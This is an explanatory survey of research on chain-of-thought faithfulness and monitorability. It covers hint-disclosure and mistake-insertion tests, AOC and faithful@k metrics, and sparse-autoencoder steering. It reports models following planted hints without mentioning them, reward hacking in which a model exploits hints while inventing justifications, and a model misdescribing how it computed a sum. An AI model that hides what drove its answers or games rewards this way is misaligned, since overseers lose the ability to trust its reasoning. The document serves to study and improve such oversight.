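# Faithfulness of chain-of-thought reasoning, and whether single internal features can tune it

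## Chains of thought, faithfulness and internal features

A chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its final answer. For example, suppose Maria buys 4 boxes of 12 pens and gives away 9 pens, and a user asks a model how many she has left. The model might write "4 × 12 = 48. 48 − 9 = 39." and then answer 39. An ordinary model will usually write text like this if the user asks it to think step by step. A reasoning model does it without being asked, because its developers trained it to write a long chain of thought before answering. They usually do this with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well.

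The two lines about the pens may describe how the model got to 39, but the way it generates text doesn't guarantee that. The model writes all its text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it could have computed 39 as soon as it read the question. Faithfulness is the degree to which a chain of thought reflects the computation that produced the answer. Researchers have tried to measure it for several years, and some now ask whether adjusting one small component inside the network can raise or lower it.

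### Faithfulness and its neighbours

The definition of faithfulness predates chain-of-thought reasoning. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) discussed explanations of language software in general. They distinguished faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's real reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. They worried about a judge seeing a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that reads well but has little to do with how the system reached the prediction. They argued that a test of faithfulness should use neither people's opinion of the explanation nor the known right answers, since wrong predictions need explaining just as much as right ones. They also wanted a graded scale, because every explanation leaves something out and would therefore fail a yes-or-no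 test.

A chain's correctness is therefore separate from its faithfulness. Suppose the model writes "4 × 12 = 46. 46 − 9 = 37." and answers 37. The answer is wrong, but the chain may be entirely faithful if the model actually made that multiplication error and carried it forward. Now suppose it writes "4 × 12 = 46. 48 − 9 = 39." The answer is right, but the 48 cannot have come from the first equation. Barez, Wu and colleagues describe the same pattern in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, where the model gives a triangle's longest side as 16, then adds up the perimeter using the correct value of 13 without mentioning the change.

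Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a chain is faithful only if its steps are sound, the conclusion causally depends on them, and they disclose all the relevant causes. The chain ending in 37 fails the first condition, even if it accurately reports a botched multiplication. This standard makes sense for a doctor deciding whether to act on an explanation. It is awkward for research, because once correctness is part of the definition, researchers can't ask whether a more faithful model is more or less accurate. From here on, "faithful" has the narrower sense, which doesn't require correctness.

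Following Guan and colleagues, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, define monitorability as "a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's ...". The monitor may be a person or another model, and the property is whatever the overseer cares about, such as cheating on a coding task. A chain may be useful to one monitor but not to another. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, identify two components: legibility, whether a human can follow the text, and coverage, whether the text contains all the reasoning a human would need to reach the same output. Neither measures faithfulness, and a chain can be perfectly legible while its reasoning is confused or wrong.

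Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that faithfulness and monitorability are different properties and that each needs its own evidence. A chain of thought could describe the model's computation accurately, but in terms of chemistry that the monitor can't check. It could also misdescribe most of the computation and still contain the one sentence that reveals the model is cheating. Li, Ma and colleagues argue that anyone making a claim about oversight should state which links between computation, text and monitor have been tested and which are assumed.

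Faithfulness is also hard to measure because nobody can yet read off a model's internal computation as a line of reasoning and compare the text with it. Every test is therefore indirect. For example, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, measure faithfulness by testing whether the chain helps an observer predict how the model will answer related questions. A full transcript of the computation would not be desirable even if someone could produce it. As Bürger and colleagues point out, a useful chain is an abstraction that includes the key factors and steps and leaves out the rest. What counts as a key factor is partly a matter of judgement, which makes the measurements vague too.

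### Two questions about one text

Research on faithfulness mainly asks whether a chain of thought mentions what influenced the answer, and whether the answer depends on the chain of thought. These two questions can easily have different answers.

Suppose the pen problem also includes the line "The answer key gives 41." One model writes "4 × 12 = 48. 48 − 9 = 41." and answers 41. If it takes its final answer from the last line it wrote, changing that 41 to 40 would change its answer to 40. Its answer then depends on the text, even though the text doesn't mention the answer key. A second model writes "The key gives 41, so I will go with 41. Four boxes hold 48 pens." and also answers 41. This text mentions the key, but the answer doesn't depend on the text, because the model settled on 41 while reading the question and would still answer 41 if someone deleted the chain or filled it with different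 sums. Both models are wrong, but that doesn't follow from whether the text mentions the key or whether the answer depends on the text.

Bürger and colleagues give a more realistic version of the first model. A system diagnoses a patient from symptoms, age and laboratory values in unfamiliar units. It cannot reach the diagnosis without writing out the unit conversions, but it can factor in the patient's age in a single pass through the network, without writing about it. The chain of thought is therefore necessary for the answer but can omit a factor that shaped it.

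The second model is a case of post-hoc reasoning, a chain of thought written to support an answer the model had already reached. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) observe in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that a chain of thought appearing before the answer does not show that it caused the answer. They also note that post-hoc reasoning can happen to be accurate, and that reasoning that does drive the answer can still be unfaithful, for instance if the model encodes information in its phrasing that no human reader would notice.

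To test whether a chain of thought mentions what influenced the answer, researchers plant a hint in the prompt, such as the answer key, and look for it in the chain. To test whether the answer depends on the chain, they alter the chain, often by inserting a mistake, and check whether the answer changes. A good score on one kind of test does not imply a good score on the other.

### The case for reading the text anyway

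*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest argument for relying on a reasoning model's chain of thought even though it can mislead in all these ways. In it, a large group of researchers at AI companies, universities and government institutes propose that an automated monitor should read the chain of thought and flag anything suspicious, so that someone can block the action, replace it with a safer one or look more closely.

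Their main reason is architectural. Nearly all leading models are transformers, networks that process text through a stack of layers. Within one pass, information moves only up the stack, so a result from a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model writes a token and then reads it. A computation that needs enough consecutive steps therefore has to go through the written text at some point, and the chain serves as the model's working memory. Models also learn from human writing, so by default they tend to use that memory in ways that people can understand. Korbak and colleagues call this combination the externalized reasoning property. It applies only to hard tasks, and the pen problem is much too short to require written reasoning.

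A model may write out its reasoning even when the task doesn't force it to. This tendency is called a propensity, as distinct from a necessity. It can help a monitor, but it is less dependable than necessity because training could remove the habit without making the model less capable.

In the simplest form of training for reasoning models, the reward depends only on the final output, and the chain receives no direct reward for looking good. The chain may therefore contain things that a polished answer would leave out, such as an intention to cheat. The authors call the opportunity fragile because these conditions could change. Developers might start rewarding the chain for being short or inoffensive, and human raters who see it might unintentionally reward one that looks nice. Reinforcement learning on a much larger scale could let the text drift away from readable English, and new architectures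 might do long reasoning in numbers without writing it out.

Korbak and colleagues do not claim that the chain of thought is complete. On a hard task, some reasoning must appear in it, but the incriminating part may not, as the diagnosis example shows. They also leave open whether the worst harms need much reasoning. They recommend adding monitoring to other safety methods. They are lukewarm about faithfulness tests because these are a proxy for monitorability, typically use simple question answering, and do not distinguish a model that has to reason in writing from one that merely tends to.

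Outside AI safety, the concern is misplaced trust. Barez and colleagues estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treat them as a way of interpreting the model. They imagine a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, while the chain of thought reads "no obstacles ahead". Engineers would then look for the wrong fault. A medical system might likewise justify a recommendation in plausible clinical terms and omit the spurious correlation behind it.

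### Activations, directions and features

Checking a chain of thought against the model's computation requires looking inside the model. As the model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Each list is a vector in a space with one dimension per number, and a direction is any vector in that space. A common way to find a direction for self-doubt, for example, is to average the activations over texts in which the model doubts itself and subtract the average over texts in which it does not.

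Single numbers in the list are hard to interpret, because the same number may be high for several unrelated reasons. The superposition hypothesis offers an explanation: networks represent far more concepts than they have neurons, by giving the concepts overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller piece of machinery that tries to undo the overlap. It rewrites each activation vector x as a sum of a few active features out of many thousands. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the standard form, which with the usual choice of ReLU is:

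f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x_hat = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. It multiplies x by a matrix, adds an offset, and applies ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero. The result f has one entry per feature, and most entries are zero. The second line, the decoder, computes x_hat, an approximation of x, by adding up the columns of W_dec, each multiplied by its feature's value. Column j, written w_j, is feature j's direction. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x_hat plus a penalty on the values in f, which pushes the autoencoder to reconstruct x accurately with few features. Implementations vary. For example, He and colleagues replace ReLU with a function that sets everything below a learned threshold to zero. They train dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features for a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

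In this toy example with two dimensions and three features, the directions are w_1 = (1, 0), w_2 = (0, 1) and w_3 = (−0.8, −0.6). These vectors are also the rows of W_enc, every entry of b_enc is −0.2, and b_dec is zero. Feature 1 is active on expressions of doubt, feature 2 on arithmetic and feature 3 on French. For the activation x = (0.1, 2.0), the encoder computes 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 for doubt, 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.8 for arithmetic and −1.28 − 0.2 = −1.48 for French. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which gives f = (0, 1.8, 0). The decoder returns x_hat = (0, 1.8), which is close to x but has lost the small amount of doubt.

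Real autoencoders also lose information. The interpretability company Goodfire notes in *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* that its own autoencoders capture only a fraction of the model's computation. Feature labels can also be wrong. A person or another model attaches a label such as "doubt" after looking at texts on which the feature is active.

### Turning a feature up or down

Steering means adding a multiple of a vector to the activations while the model runs:

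x' = x + a v

Here v is a feature's direction w_j or any other direction, and a sets the strength, with negative values pushing the opposite way. He and colleagues apply the rule at one layer, to every token except the first. If we apply it to the toy activation with a = 3, the encoder computes the following feature values from the result.

| Activation | Doubt | Arithmetic | French |
|---|---|---|---|
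| x = (0.1, 2.0) | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| x + 3w_1 = (3.1, 2.0) | 2.9 | 1.8 | 0 |
| x + 3w_3 = (−2.3, 0.2) | 0 | 0 | 1.52 |

Turning up doubt doesn't affect arithmetic, because the two directions are at right angles. Turning up French eliminates arithmetic, because w_3 points partly against w_2. Some overlap is unavoidable when thousands of features share a space of far fewer dimensions, so changing one feature usually affects others.

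Three other tools are common. Ablation sets a feature or direction to zero, or sometimes to its average value, to see what depends on it. In the toy case, removing the arithmetic feature subtracts 1.8 × (0, 1) and leaves (0.1, 0.2). Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. If a model is working on Maria's 4 boxes and activations copied from a 5-box version change its answer from 39 to 51, those activations carried the number of boxes or something computed from it. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from activations. A successful probe shows only that the information is present. Li and colleagues warn that, in a chain of thought, a probe may simply be detecting the words the model has just read back. They count a step as faithful only if the activations encode its content and this encoding helps cause the output.

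A single adjustable feature is appealing for three reasons. Steering with it would take little compute, since it adds one vector at one layer and needs no retraining. It would be reversible, because setting the coefficient a to zero restores the original model. It could also be inspected in a way that a retrained network can't, because anyone with access to the autoencoder could look up the texts on which the feature is active and check whether its label holds. Retraining changes many weights at once, and developers who reward the chain directly risk getting text that looks better but reflects less of the model's reasoning, as Korbak and colleagues describe.

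Specifying what such a feature would have to do is harder. Suppose a researcher gives a model the pen problem with "4 × 12 = 46" already written into its chain of thought, and turns up the doubt feature. If the model writes "wait, that should be 48" and answers 39, the correction may have produced the answer. Or the model may already have computed 39, and steering only made it more likely to write corrections.

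## Whether models mention the hints that change their answers

Most tests of whether a chain of thought mentions what influenced the answer are based on an experiment by Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023). Before each real question, they showed GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 several worked multiple-choice questions, rearranged so that the right option was always in the same position. The models often chose the option in that position on the real question too. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks, and that the chains of thought never mentioned the position. When the option in that position was wrong, the models still wrote detailed arguments for it.

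### The hint test step by step

Later researchers mostly plant an explicit hint. Suppose the pen problem comes with the options (A) 37, (B) 39, (C) 41 and (D) 57. The researcher first asks the plain question, and the model answers (B). The researcher then asks it again with an extra line, "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (C)." If the model still answers (B), or switches to (A) or (D), the researcher discards the case, because nothing suggests that the model followed the hint. If it switches to (C), the hint probably caused the switch. The researcher, or more often another language model acting as a judge, then reads the chain of thought to see whether it mentions the professor. Over many questions, this gives the disclosure rate:

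disclosure rate = (answers that moved to the hinted option and whose chain mentions the hint) / (all answers that moved to the hinted option)

If 20 of 100 answers change to the hinted option and the chain of thought mentions the hint in 8 of those 20, the disclosure rate is 40%. The other 80 answers don't count, so a model can follow hints very often and still have a high disclosure rate. If a model rarely follows hints, there may be too few cases to measure the rate.

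Some of the 20 answers might have moved without any hint, since a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. A chain can't disclose an influence that wasn't there. Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic correct for this by assuming that chance switches fall evenly across the options. Suppose 8 more answers moved to the two remaining options, which is 4 per option. About 4 of the 20 moves to the hinted option were then probably chance as well. That leaves 16 caused by the hint, and the corrected rate is 8/16, or 50%. In symbols:

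corrected rate = raw rate / (1 − q / ((n − 2) p))

Here p is the share of answers that moved to the hinted option, q is the share that moved to any other option, and n is the number of options. The assumption is doubtful when the hint is correct, because a model that got a question wrong the first time may well get it right on a second try. Chance switches will then land more often on the hinted option than on the others, and the correction will remove too few of them.

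### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1

In 2025 Anthropic ran the test on two reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. The hints, some correct and some wrong, included a professor's opinion, fake metadata containing an answer, and a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system and could decide whether to use the answer it found there.

Averaged across hint types, Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and R1 in 39%. For the more troubling hints, a group that includes the unauthorised access message, Claude's rate was higher, at 41%, and R1's was lower, at 19%. The chains that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Disclosure tended to be lower on harder questions.

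The researchers suspected that a model would mention hints more often if it relied more on its written reasoning. To test this, they trained an earlier snapshot of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reinforcement learning on difficult maths and coding problems, rewarding it for the outcome. The rate at which it mentioned hints rose at first, by 63% relative to the starting level on one evaluation and 41% on another. Despite much more training of the same kind, the rate then levelled off at 28% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions from many academic subjects, and at 20% on GPQA, a harder set of graduate-level science questions.

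A separate experiment rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. Choosing them is a form of reward hacking, in which a model collects reward without doing the task as intended. The model learned to exploit the hints on more than 99% of prompts, but in more than half of the test environments it mentioned them less than 2% of the time. In some chains of thought it reasoned towards the correct option and then abruptly switched, and in others it invented a justification. Anthropic illustrates this with a medical question about what raises the risk of cancer. A hint points to fish, and the model argues for fish at length without mentioning the hint.

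These results suggest that reading the chain of thought is an unreliable way to catch a model taking a simple shortcut. They are weaker evidence about complicated misbehaviour, because the hint test measures how often a model mentions an influence that it didn't need to write about. Anthropic acknowledges that the questions were not hard enough to require a chain of thought, and copying an answer out of the prompt takes almost no computation. The argument by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues that long reasoning has to pass through the text therefore doesn't apply to a task like this.

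### Twelve more models and three ways of counting

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 reasoning models from nine families, all open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters. He used 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA and six types of hint, which always pointed to a wrong option. The experiment took 41,832 runs, and in 10,276 cases a hint stated in words moved the answer to the hinted option. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint.

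Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the overall rate was 69.7%. Model size explained very little of this variation. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B both have 32 billion parameters, but their rates were 56.3% and 81.0%. Models with longer chains of thought did not disclose more. Young concludes that training matters more than scale, which is plausible, although he compared finished models whose training differed in many ways.

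These rates depend heavily on how disclosures are counted. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases. Searching for 38 text patterns, such as phrases about what the professor suggested, gave a disclosure rate of 74.4%. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the chains that matched no pattern raised it to 82.6%. Using Claude Sonnet 4 alone to judge every chain gave the 69.7% above. The gap between the combined method and Sonnet was far larger for some hints than for others.

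| Hint | Patterns plus panel | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata containing the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The answer an automated grader expects | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| An answer obtained without authorisation | 88.4% | 79.4% |

When the hint was a professor's opinion, the combined method counted 883 chains that Sonnet rejected, while Sonnet counted only 2 that the combined method rejected. They differed mainly because the pattern list accepted any matching phrase, whereas Sonnet had to judge whether the chain presented the hint as a reason for the answer. For example, a chain might begin "The professor says (C), but let me work it out" and then give an unrelated argument for (C). The pattern list counts this as disclosure, but a strict judge may not.

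The choice of method can also change the models' ranking. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 under the combined method, with 98.9%, and seventh under Sonnet, with 68.3%. In *Lie to Me*, Young suggests that models find it harder to acknowledge social pressure than rule-breaking, perhaps because their training encourages them to flag ethical problems. Sonnet's figures fit that explanation, but under the combined method models disclose the professor's opinion more often than any other hint. Young had no human labels to check either method against, so we can't tell from his data which is more accurate. A bare mention may be enough for a monitor that only needs an alert, but not for someone who wants to know why the model answered (C).

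### Right hints and wrong hints

The hints in Young's study were all wrong. Cornish and Rogers (2025) tested both right and wrong hints in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They gave R1 a set of 445 short logic puzzles about the order of objects, such as five birds on a branch. Their strong hint was a supposed developer's note stating that the correct answer was (A). This hint was helpful in the 146 puzzles where (A) was correct and harmful in the other 299. In a weaker hint, the user said they thought the answer was (A) and asked for the model's opinion.

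R1 mentioned the strong hint in 283 of the 299 harmful cases (94.6%) but only 2 of the 146 helpful ones (1.4%). It mentioned the weak hint in 29.8% of harmful cases and 4% of helpful ones. Cornish and Rogers counted every puzzle, including the great majority where the answer stayed the same, so these percentages don't measure how often R1 disclosed a hint that changed its answer. R1 solved all but one of the puzzles without a hint, so helpful hints could change almost none of its answers. The strong hint changed a correct answer to (A) in 31 cases, and R1 mentioned the hint in 30 of them. In one example, R1 reached (B), noted that this contradicted the developer's note, failed to reconcile the two, and answered (A) with a caveat.

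An innocent explanation for much of the difference is that a hint gives the model something to write about when it contradicts the model's own solution, but not when it agrees. But the helpful hints seem to have had some effect. R1 rechecked its work or considered alternatives in about 62% of cases without a hint, 45.2% with the strong helpful hint, and 99.7% with the strong harmful one. If R1 stopped checking early because the hint confirmed its answer, the hint influenced how it worked in a way that the text almost never mentioned. Cornish and Rogers add that they could only observe the rechecking described in the chain of thought, which may not match the underlying computation.

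R1 has received five quite different scores across studies of this kind, the most varied record of any model. In *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) tested seven types of cue and found that reasoning models described the cues that influenced them much more reliably than ordinary models did. According to Barez and colleagues, R1 mentioned the cues 59% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model from the same company, mentioned them 7% of the time.

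| Test of DeepSeek R1 | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, right and wrong hints | 39% |
| Chua and Evans, seven types of cue | 59% |
| Young, wrong hints, Sonnet 4 as judge | 74.8% |
| Young, same cases, patterns plus panel | 94.8% |
| Cornish and Rogers, strong wrong hint | 97% (30 of 31) |

Young attributes the difference between his 74.8% and the original 39% to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader standard for what counts as acknowledgement. The mix of right and wrong hints may be another cause. Claude, GPT, Gemini and open-weight models are all more likely to disclose a hint they follow when it is wrong. This comparison is rough because a correct hint can only change an answer that would otherwise be wrong, and strong models give few wrong answers.

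Newer models are harder to test. Recent Claude models follow wrong hints less often than models from early 2025 did, so the same number of questions yields fewer usable cases. Many of the newest closed models also provide only a summary of their reasoning. The GPT-5.6 models, for example, follow wrong hints fairly often and rarely seem to mention them, but the judge has only the summary, which may omit hints mentioned in the full reasoning.

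### What reaches the final answer

After its chain of thought, a reasoning model usually writes a shorter response for the user. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint and searched the two texts separately for words connected with the hint. The words appeared only in the chain of thought in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, only in the response in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%.

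Where the hint was mentioned varied widely between models and also depended on the type of hint. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, used words connected with the hint in 93.0% of its chains of thought but in none of its 819 responses. Qwen3.5-27B used such words in the chain of thought alone in only 19.6% of cases. Models that followed the professor usually mentioned him in both the chain of thought and the response, while those that used an answer obtained without authorisation mostly mentioned it in the chain of thought alone.

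The search was crude because its list included common words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can appear in a chain of thought for reasons unrelated to the hint. They are more likely to appear in a long text than a short one, which probably inflates the gap. In *Lie to Me*, Young describes the models as suppressing the acknowledgement in their outputs, but the data don't establish this. A response that states an option with a brief justification will leave out most of the chain of thought, whatever it contains. Young later proposes that the pattern is a by-product of training that rewards only correct answers. Whatever the cause, someone who reads only the response will miss most of the evidence that the model used a hint.

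### Whether leaving something out is unfaithful

So far, this section has treated a chain of thought that omits the hint as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that this confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A network does a great deal of computation in parallel, which a chain of thought has to compress into a sequence of words. The chain may describe part of that computation accurately and leave out the hint, just as a true account of a decision may omit one of the reasons.

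They began by reproducing the usual result. In three small models, with three question sets and three types of hint, at least 80% of the chains that followed a hint failed to mention it. They then reasoned that if an omission is just compression, the hint should turn up in some of the chains when the model answers the same question many times. Their measure, faithful@k, is the chance that at least one of k chains mentions the hint:

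faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of sampled answers that changed to the hinted option, c is the number of those whose chain of thought mentions the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 10 answers changed and 2 of their chains mention the hint, faithful@1 is 0.2 and faithful@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78.

With 128 samples per question and the professor hint, faithful@16 was close to 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B and below 0.5 for the two Llama models. When the hint was in the metadata or was a set of black squares marking the suggested option, the scores hardly rose in these models. In Qwen3-32B, a larger reasoning model, they rose for all three hints, most of all for the professor hint. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as evidence of incompleteness. They argue that if models were faithful at random, the scores would rise similarly for every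 hint.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. If each chain independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 chains would give a score of about 0.9. If the chance were one in a thousand, the score at 16 would still be under 0.02, which would look flat on a graph. Different base rates could therefore produce both patterns. The judge model was also inaccurate, since only 36% of the chains it marked as mentioning the hint did so, and it found only 31% of the chains that did. Zaman and Srivastava repeated some of their other analyses on chains that contained none of the hint's words, and the findings held. They did not run this check on faithful@k, where false positives add up as k grows.

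Their second argument concerns causes. They took chains that the model had written under the influence of a hint but that didn't mention it, and measured two effects:

direct effect = average of p(question with hint, original chain) − p(question, original chain)

indirect effect = average of p(question, hinted chain) − p(question, original chain)

Here p is the probability that the model gives to the hinted option. The direct effect measures how much the hint changes p when the chain stays the same. The indirect effect measures how much the altered chain changes p when the hint is removed from the question. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three question sets. Part of the hint's influence therefore passed through the chain, even though the chain never mentioned the professor. With the metadata hint, the direct effect was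 usually larger than the indirect effect.

This is good evidence that such chains affect the model's answer, but it doesn't show that they accurately report how the model reached it. The argument that fish causes cancer would also have an indirect effect, because reading a persuasive case for fish makes a model more likely to answer "fish".

Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but argue that any notable amount of it is still dangerous. They add that a high disclosure rate would not prove the reasoning faithful, since a chain can mention the hint and still contain steps that played no part in the answer. Zaman and Srivastava are right that a missing hint doesn't make the rest of the chain false. But for an overseer who needs to know about the hint, it matters little what the omission is called. The chain has poor coverage, in the terms of Emmons, Zimmermann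 and colleagues, and a monitor reading a single chain is not helped by a mention in one of the other 15. A chain with gaps can still be useful for other purposes. Young notes that Sydney Von Arx and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argued in 2025 that reasoning text can be informative even when it is unfaithful.

### Omissions without a planted hint

All these hints are artificial, so Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning in ordinary prompts. They found that on hard competition problems, including some from the Putnam exam for university students, models occasionally made a nonsensical simplification or a leap in logic and still gave the correct solution, without acknowledging the gap. Barez and colleagues, who summarise this work, think such models may be relying on memorised patterns that they don't write down. A correct answer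 after an invalid step suggests that something other than the written argument produced the answer, but it doesn't show what that was.

Jack Lindsey and colleagues examined the internals of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it solved a much simpler problem, adding 36 and 59. They traced part of the answer to features that work like a lookup table, including one for adding something near 36 to something near 60. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the standard school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. It gave this explanation after the answer, so it isn't quite the same as a chain of thought that comes before one. But the explanation contained no error that would have made a reader suspicious. Barez and colleagues point out that the text can remain coherent despite a shortcut like this, in which case only examining the model's internals will reveal it.

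## Testing reasoning by inserting mistakes

A chain of thought can mention every hint and still have no effect on the answer. Many tests of whether the answer depends on the chain of thought build on a set that Lanham and colleagues published in 2023.

### One wrong sentence

Suppose a model gets the pen problem with the options (A) 37, (B) 39, (C) 41 and (D) 57, and writes three sentences: "Four boxes hold 4 × 12 = 48 pens. She gives away 9, so 48 − 9 = 39 are left. The answer is (B)." A researcher has a language model write a mistaken version of the first sentence, "Four boxes hold 4 × 12 = 46 pens." The researcher swaps it in, deletes the two sentences that followed, lets the original model finish the chain as if it had written the mistake itself, and then asks for its final answer. If the model continues with "46 − 9 = 37" and chooses (A), the mistake has changed the answer. If it still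 chooses (B), the researcher records no change, whether the model pointed out the error or just carried on with 48.

If inserting a mistake into the reasoning changes the model's answer, that is good evidence that the model was using the text. An unchanged answer suggests post-hoc reasoning but could have other explanations.

Lanham and colleagues ran the test on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Their model had 175 billion parameters and was trained as an assistant, but it was not a reasoning model, and its chains of thought averaged only four sentences. They judged at least 80% of the inserted mistakes to be plausible. Some of the rest may not have been mistakes at all, in which case an unchanged answer would not show whether the model relied on its reasoning.

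Multiple choice causes a further problem, because a mistaken chain can lead to a number that isn't among the options. In one example from Lanham and colleagues, the right answer is 7.2%, the chain with the mistake arrives at 6%, and the model chooses 4.67%. They remark that the model often picks the nearest option in this situation, but 7.2% is slightly nearer to 6%. If the model had chosen 7.2%, they would have recorded no change in its answer, even though it had followed the mistake.

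### The area over the curve

The effect of a mistake depends on where it is, so Lanham and colleagues test every position and summarise the results in one number. For chains with n sentences, let s_n(x) be the share of answers that stay the same when a fraction x of the chain comes before the mistake. The area over the curve, or AOC, is the area between this curve and the line at 100%:

AOC_n = ∫ (1 − s_n(x)) dx, for x from 0 to 1

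AOC = Σ w_n × AOC_n

Here w_n is the share of all chains that have n sentences. An AOC of zero means no mistake changes the answer, and a higher AOC means the answer depends more on the text. Each length needs its own curve because the possible positions of a mistake differ. In a two-sentence chain, a mistake can come after 0% or 50% of the text, while in a four-sentence chain it can also come after 25% or 75%. The weights keep a few unusually long or short chains from dominating the result.

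In this invented example, 40% of the chains have two sentences and 60% have four. Each cell shows the share of answers that stay the same. The last column is 100% because the chain is intact.

| Text before the mistake | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sentences | 60% | – | 80% | – | 100% |
| Four sentences | 40% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |

For the two-sentence chains, the shares of changed answers are 0.4, 0.2 and 0. Joining these points with straight lines gives an average of 0.3 over the first half of the chain and 0.1 over the second, so AOC_2 = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.20. For the four-sentence chains, the averages over the four quarters are 0.55, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.05, so AOC_4 = 0.25 × 1.20 = 0.30. The weighted total is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.26.

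### What the tests showed in 2023

Lanham and colleagues also cut the chain short after each sentence, without inserting a mistake, and asked the model to answer immediately. If the model already answers (B) after one sentence about the pens, the other two sentences made no difference to its answer. They calculated an AOC for this truncation test in the same way. Five of the eight question sets show the range of results.

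| Questions | AOC, truncation | AOC, mistakes | Accuracy gained from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | +15.3 points |
| LogiQA (logic from a civil service exam) | 0.26 | 0.31 | +1.0 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| MMLU (academic exams) | 0.12 | 0.21 | +3.8 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | +0.8 |

The model's answers depended heavily on its chain of thought for algebra and hardly at all for easy science questions, where its accuracy was 96% with or without a chain. But how much the answers depended on the chain was only loosely related to how much the chain improved accuracy. On LogiQA, the chain often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one percentage point, and on HellaSwag it made the model less accurate.

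Two other tests checked whether a chain helps in ways other than through its stated reasoning. In one, a language model reworded the beginning of the chain without seeing the question, and the original model continued from there. Accuracy barely changed, so the benefit probably did not come from information hidden in the wording. In the other, Lanham and colleagues replaced the whole chain with rows of dots, which gave the model extra tokens to compute over but no reasoning. The dots didn't raise accuracy on any question set and slightly lowered it on some.

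Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes by counting how often the answer changed when the model wrote a chain first. On seven of the eight question sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. Models smaller than 13 billion got little benefit from written reasoning. On addition problems of controlled difficulty, models depended less on the chain when they were larger or the sums were easier. The researchers concluded that anyone who needs faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model. That goes further than the data, which show only that large models could often reach the same answer without the chain. A chain that the model didn't need may still accurately describe how it reached its answer.

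### Harder questions

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, examined the role of difficulty in much more detail. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, corrupted one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, and made the model continue from there. The questions came from GSM8K (school maths word problems), MMLU, and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). The table shows how often each model followed the mistake to a wrong answer.

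| Questions | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| MMLU | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

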